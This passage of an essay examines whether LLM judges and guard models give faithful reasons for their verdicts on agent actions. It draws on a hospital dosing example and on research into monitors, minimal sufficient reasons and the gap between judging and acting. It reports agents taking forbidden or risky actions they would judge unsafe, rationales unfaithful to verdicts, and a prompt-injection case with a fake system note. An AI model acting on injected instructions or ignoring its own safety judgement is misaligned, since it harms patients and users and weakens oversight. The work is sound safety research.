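| Enter the usual dose on the form | 0.31 |
| Submit the form | 0.12 |

The scores help a reviewer find the doubtful step. Submitting the form scores lowest, but the problem starts one step earlier, where the score first drops. The reviewer still can't tell from the scores what the fault is.

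The reviewer can learn more by scoring the alternatives given the same history. If the judge gives 0.31 to the usual dose, 0.42 to a lower dose without asking the doctor, and 0.93 to asking the doctor, the reviewer can see that the judge rates asking highest. This helps because people who ask why an action was wrong often want to know what the agent should have done instead.

Someone with a model of the environment can test a comparison of this kind. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, did this with a simulated cleaning robot. A model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a formal model, found the situations in which the robot's next action led directly to a safety violation. GPT-4 Turbo then explained the mistake and proposed another action, and the model checker recalculated the risk. With the proposed actions,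 the robot's chance of running out of energy fell from 60% to 41%. Always taking the robot's own second choice raised it to 66%. But the researchers judged only about three quarters of 44 explanations to be correct, so a better action does not guarantee a correct explanation.

To learn which facts produced a score, a tester can delete records from the history and score the actions again:

| Deleted from the history | Usual dose | Lower dose without asking | Ask the doctor |
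|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| The kidney test | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| The rule that only doctors change doses | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| The patient's blood group | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The kidney test accounts for the usual dose's low score, and the rule about doctors accounts for the lower dose's. The blood group has almost no effect, which is correct. But deleting one record at a time can miss a decisive fact. If a nurse's note repeats the abnormal result, deleting either the note or the laboratory report leaves the score near 0.31, so both look irrelevant. The tester has to delete both at once to see the effect.

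Finally, the judge can write a rationale, such as "The dose is too high for this patient's kidney function, and the doctor has not seen the test." Both statements are true, and both are good reasons to stop. The table is evidence that the first reason helps explain the score. To test the second, the tester adds a record showing that the doctor has read the result and confirmed the dose. If the score only moves from 0.31 to 0.32, the second reason had almost no influence on the verdict, even though a pharmacist would agree with it.

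Neither the score nor the judge's reasons show why the agent entered the usual dose. To find out, the tester has to rerun the agent with a normal test result in the history. If the agent enters the usual dose equally often in both cases, it ignored the result. The judge's rationale is useful because it describes what the agent should have noticed, but it doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the result, misread it or considered it unimportant.

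### The argument for relying on the judge

Anyone who wants to use the judge's rationale as the explanation of an action needs four premises:

1. The verdict is right.
2. The rationale is faithful, meaning that it names what in fact determined the verdict.
3. The agent acted on the same reasons.
4. A reader can check the reasons.

Even the better guards make too many errors for us to assume the first premise, and the other three premises can be false even when the verdict is right.

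The third can't be true of an action that the judge rejects, because the judge's reasons are then reasons against the action and can't be the agent's reasons for taking it. At best they show what the agent neglected. The argument can therefore succeed only for actions that the judge approves, and people seldom ask for explanations of those.

### Whether the rationale matches the verdict

Developers usually train a judge to reach the right verdict, which does little to make its reasons sound. *Judging the Justification* (2026) argues that training on verdicts alone can't separate a well-justified judgement from a correct one with flawed reasoning. It cites a study, RationaleRM, in which reward models were highly accurate on standard tests but still wrote flawed rationales. Those models also did poorly when their scores served as the reward in training.

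StepGuard, the guard model that checks each tool call, shows how this gap can arise. It is instructed to write four to seven sentences on the evidence behind an action, the intent, the consequences and the decision, and then give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues created examples for the first round of training by giving GPT-5.4 the safety label and risk category that their data generator had already assigned, and having it write a response to fit them. They discarded responses that didn't match. The later reinforcement learning rewarded only the label and the category. StepGuard therefore learned to write the kind of reasons that go with a given verdict, but neither stage included a check on whether those reasons had produced the verdict.

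A judge's reasons can still be good. In one test case, a user asks an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares, but the request contains a fake system note with an instruction to publish a fraud allegation instead. The agent publishes only the verified signal. StepGuard correctly explains in its analysis that the agent resisted the instruction, and gives the verdict "safe". Because StepGuard writes its analysis first, the analysis could also have influenced the verdict. A tester could find out only by changing the action so that the agent published the allegation, then checking whether both the analysis and the verdict changed.

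In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a related test on five small language models that judged summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries of a document came from the same model and had the same content in different words. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with a meaningless badge. A judge that relied only on the texts would have given the same verdict and reasons whatever the labels.

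In one condition, the judges saw the swapped labels first and then the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict followed by a short explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped, as they still changed their verdict in 76% to 82% of cases. In another test, the researchers rewrote one summary in a more confident tone, and the judges that used these criteria were the most affected. The criteria seem to have given them more ways to justify a preference that came from the tone.

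A third procedure worked better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the relevant passages, without giving a verdict. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone. These judges changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases after learning the true labels. Part of the improvement may come from their tendency to declare ties. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges with no special procedure almost never did. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but the result doesn't show that the notes would stop a judge from changing its verdict when one option is better.

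The study also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same, but this evidence is weaker. It reports distances of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is identical and 0.5 is roughly unrelated. Taken literally, these distances mean that two explanations of the same verdict were nearly opposite, so they may not match the formula given for them. Another measure varied widely between models. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the wording of the labels, compared with at most about 10% in three of the other models. The study reports no confidence intervals, and all five models were small.

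Tapwal and colleagues describe this kind of stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always wrote "this action follows hospital policy" would be stable but explain nothing. Besides staying the same when irrelevant facts change, a faithful rationale has to change when the facts that determined the verdict do.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

For a decision made by explicit rules, it is possible to say exactly what a correct reason is. Suppose a hospital's software blocks a renewal in two situations:

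- The kidney test is abnormal and the dose is the usual one.
- The dose has changed and no doctor has approved the change.

A renewal comes in with an abnormal test, the usual dose, no approved change and a patient aged over 65. The software blocks it. A set of facts is sufficient if it fixes this decision whatever the other facts are. In symbols, let $g$ be the rule, $x$ the case and $S$ a set of its facts. $S$ is sufficient if

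$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{for every case } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

A sufficient set of facts is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. This renewal has two such reasons. The abnormal test and the usual dose are enough together because they trigger the first rule. The abnormal test and the lack of an approved change are also enough, because one of the two rules then applies whatever the dose is. Neither reason includes the patient's age.

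Changing one fact at a time wouldn't reveal this. A normal test result would let the renewal through, but changing only the dose would trigger the second rule, and the renewal would still be blocked. An explanation limited to facts that flip the decision on their own would therefore cite only the test result. But an abnormal result isn't sufficient to block the renewal, because the software would allow it if the dose were changed with a doctor's approval.

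*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) also defines necessary reasons, which are the smallest sets of facts that could flip the decision if they changed. Here one set is the test result, and the other is the dose together with the approval. These reasons are more useful to a doctor who wants to get the prescription through, because they amount to "get a normal test, or approve a different dose".

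A decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons, so two different rationales may both be correct. In an example from Darwiche and Ji, a program admits an applicant called Luna who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich town and has applied before. There are four minimal sufficient reasons for admitting her. One is her exam result, grades and home town; another is her grades, work experience and home town. All four include the home town, because the program would have rejected her if she came from a poorer one. A rationale that mentioned only her exam result and grades would be accurate about Luna but would hide the bias.

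### GlassGate

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely language models can find these reasons. Its rule list, GlassGate, decides whether to allow an agent's tool call. As in the paper's experiment with flawed judges, a program can check every combination of ten facts, so it can list every minimal sufficient reason for each decision.

In one case, an analyst's agent tries to email passwords to a public address. The session has no authentication, the declared intent is destructive, and there have been two earlier violations. GlassGate blocks the email. The tool, the public address and the passwords together are the only minimal sufficient reason. The other three facts look suspicious but don't affect the decision. The rule on destructive intent covers only tools that change or delete data, and the rules on authentication and past violations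 apply only to requests that need more access than this one. Blocked requests contain 3.55 such distractors on average, so a judge that cited every suspicious fact would usually give the wrong reason.

The models saw a request and the decision on it, but not the rules. They had thirty turns to ask for the decision on an altered request or whether a set of facts was sufficient. The table shows how often their final answer was sufficient and how often it was exactly a minimal sufficient reason.

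| Model | Sufficient | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to remove unneeded facts | 83% | 75% |
| Small model trained on GlassGate | 98% | 92% |
| The same small model on three other policies | 94% | 48% |

Flash-Lite's answers were nearly always sufficient because they cited about two facts too many. The same instruction to remove any fact the decision didn't need raised its share of exact answers to 43%. Sonnet scored low mostly because it answered 55 of the 120 requests in prose instead of the required form and got zero for them. It was exact on 92% of the rest. Claude Opus 5 was exact on all 21 requests it agreed to answer, but these were easier than average.

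The small model, with four billion parameters, had learned from worked examples of a simple procedure. The procedure starts with all ten facts, removes them one at a time, and puts a fact back if the remaining set is no longer sufficient. After ten checks, the remaining facts are always a minimal sufficient reason. On access policies that the small model hadn't trained on, its answers were still sufficient but often included unnecessary facts. Haiku with the added instruction was exact on all 47 requests it tried from those policies.

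These results are encouraging about explanations, but they don't support the second premise, because the models were explaining a separate program and could run experiments on it. A judge that explains its own verdict normally runs no experiments. The results suggest that it would be better to have a separate system query the judge. Where the decision comes from explicit rules, an ordinary program does this perfectly with ten checks, and a language model is needed only to put the answer into words.

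Approvals are harder to explain than refusals. GlassGate blocks a request as soon as one rule applies, so the minimal reasons for a block contain two or three facts. It allows a request only if none of its eight blocking rules applies, so the minimal reasons for an approval contain three to six. Similarly, a judge can explain why it stopped a prescription by citing one laboratory result, but to explain why it allowed one, it would have to cover the patient's allergies, the other drugs and everything else that could have been wrong.

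### When judgement and action come apart

The third premise may not hold even when the judge and the agent are the same model. In the SameFact experiment, models were more sensitive to a decisive fact when judging an action than when choosing one. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, a different team (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked inside three open models to find out why.

In each of 60 test scenarios, the agent was able to take an action that the stated policy forbade. The researchers asked each model whether to allow or block the action. Separately, they calculated whether the model preferred that action to the alternatives when choosing what to do next. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "block" but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 scenarios, Mistral Small in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

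The models still had information about which actions were permitted while they were choosing. A simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity while it was judging, could also tell permitted from forbidden actions while the model was choosing. At the best layer, it ranked the two correctly 76% to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the activity that controlled the verdict had little control over the choice. A change in internal activity that reliably pushed each model's verdict towards "block" had, when applied while the model was choosing, only 1% to 4% of the effect of a change designed for the choice itself.

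So a model can give a sound reason for blocking an action, have the same information when it acts, and still act for other reasons. The experiment measured preferences among a fixed list of actions in a simulated workspace, and larger models may behave differently. Adding an explicit "block" to the text the model read before choosing shifted its preferences strongly. This is reassuring for anyone who uses a judge as a safeguard, because a verdict can guide the agent if the agent receives it as an input, even though the agent doesn't reliably act on the judgement it would have given if asked.

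*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its three tests drew on the same 328 risky runs. In one run, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Models recognised more than 98% of the risks when given a short, general description, but 60% to 88% when they read the actual run. When they had to continue the run themselves from just before the mistake, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

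The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored perfectly. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, which makes the last test harder than ordinary work. An agent passed that test only if another language model gave it the highest possible safety mark. But the ordering was the same for all the models, and Tang and colleagues found no sign that more capable models had a smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

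They also used the gap to make the agent safer. A separate copy of the model checked each proposed action, with the help of a component that rewrote the run as a short, general description. This raised GPT-4o's rate of safe actions from 9% to 72%. If the same model can catch a mistake that it would otherwise make, its criticism is evidence about the action, but poor evidence about why the agent chose it, since the agent evidently wasn't applying that criticism at the time.

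### Whether readers can check the reasons

A rationale is easy to check if it cites something the reader can look up. A pharmacist who reads "the kidney test of two days ago is abnormal" can open the report in a few seconds, but "this action is inconsistent with safe prescribing" doesn't cite anything to check. Training can also encourage padding, which makes a rationale slower to check and the important facts harder to find.

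A persuasive rationale could also make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Reviewers can already be careless, as Anthropic's testers were, and a plausible reason gives them less cause to open the record. But a reason that names the right record makes it quicker to open, so the effect could go either way, depending on the staff and the design of the screen.

The hospital could measure it by showing some pharmacists the verdict alone and others the verdict with its rationale, and including some wrong verdicts on purpose. It would have to count the wrong verdicts separately. Suppose that 90 of 100 verdicts are right, and the pharmacists respond like this:

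| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77 |
| Verdict and rationale | 86 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88 |

In this invented example, the rationales raise the number of correct decisions from 77 to 88, mostly because the pharmacists reject fewer correct verdicts. But the pharmacists also accept more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong verdict lets a dangerous dose reach a patient, the rationales make the hospital less safe even though more decisions are correct.

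### Justification may be enough

A defender of learned judges can reply that the second and third premises are unnecessary. A pharmacist who has to release or stop a prescription needs to know whether the dose is right. If the judge's rationale cites an abnormal test result, and the pharmacist confirms that the result is abnormal and the dose too high, the pharmacist should stop the prescription, regardless of whether the result produced the judge's verdict or what went on inside the agent. On this view, the rationale serves as a list of things for the pharmacist to check.

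This is a strong reply for decisions about a single action. *Judging the Justification* builds on the same idea by training judges on preferences between rationales as well as between verdicts. A rationale counts as good if it gives valid, well-supported reasons for the verdict, even if it doesn't match a reference explanation. The trained judges also became more consistent when choosing between two answers. The share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders rose by up to 14.8 percentage points, so the order of the answers, which is irrelevant, had less influence on their verdicts.

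The reply is weaker when the verdict is to approve, because a pharmacist can confirm every statement in a rationale and still miss an allergy it leaves out. Someone checking the account of Luna's exam and grades could miss an omission in the same way. The reply is also weaker when the hospital wants to predict or correct behaviour. To predict whether an agent will ask about the next abnormal test, or work out how to retrain one that didn't, developers need to know what influences the agent, and they can't learn that from a justification of one past action.

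### Training on people's reasons

If judges write poor reasons because they learned from verdicts, developers could collect reasons as well. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated car racing. People watched pairs of short clips, chose the one they preferred, and said whether safety was the reason, for example because the car in the other clip had driven onto the grass.

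A reward model $\hat r$ then learned from the choices. If $d$ is the difference between the total rewards of the two clips, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Training pushes $p$ towards a label $\mu$. If judges don't give reasons, $\mu$ is 1 whenever they prefer the first clip. If they do, $\mu$ can be 0.75 for an ordinary preference and closer to 1 for one based on safety. The prediction matches the label when $d = \log\left(\mu/(1 - \mu)\right)$, which is 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 2.9 for a label of 0.95. The model therefore learns a much larger difference in reward for preferences based on safety. A pharmacist could use the same scheme to record that they preferred asking the doctor to using the usual dose for safety, but preferred a shorter message as a matter of taste.

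Kazantzidis and colleagues report that people's safety reasons can make the resulting driving significantly safer, or strengthen the aspect of safety that a person cares about most, though they may somewhat reduce performance or other aspects of safety. But the method turns each reason into a number, and the trained reward model outputs only a score. When a user says "because of the grass", the model is trained to penalise something in that clip more heavily, but it still has to learn that the grass was responsible. People's reasons can therefore improve a judge's verdicts without making the judge better at explaining them.

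### Explaining the judge

If the judge's rationale can't be trusted on its own, a developer might have a second model grade it, but that model's verdict and any rationale it gives would need grading too. There is little evidence that the second grade would be reliable. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had language models assess the reasons offered for predicted outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In most settings, the models' assessments showed only fair agreement with a legal expert's. The study used 30 documents, too few to treat even that result as reliable, and the models often gave different assessments of the same document.

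Researchers can also look inside the judge. Chen and colleagues pushed verdicts towards "block" by changing the judge's internal activity, which shows that researchers can find something a verdict depends on without relying on anything the model writes. But a pattern of internal activity isn't a reason that a pharmacist can read, and it doesn't reveal which record in the history produced it. Such patterns can mislead. At one layer of Gemma, the activity that controlled the verdict and the activity that controlled the choice overlapped about 24 times as much as chance would predict, yet changing the activity there had almost no effect on the choice. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial judge won't have.

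The regress stops at a check that doesn't depend on a learned model's opinion. For permissions and other explicit rules, the program that makes the decision can also output the exact reason. For a learned judge, a tester can approximate this test by keeping the cited records fixed, varying the others and counting how often the verdict changes. If a judge cites the kidney test and the dose, and its verdict stays the same across 299 random variations of the other records, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variations would change it.

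This method doesn't require trusting the judge's rationale, and it would expose the judge that wrote about the doctor but ignored whether the doctor had seen the test. But a random variation will rarely include the one drug that interacts with this patient's prescription, so the 1% that the method can't rule out may contain the cases that matter most. The method also explains only the judge, so a hospital that wants to know why its agent chose the usual dose has to vary the same records and run the agent again.
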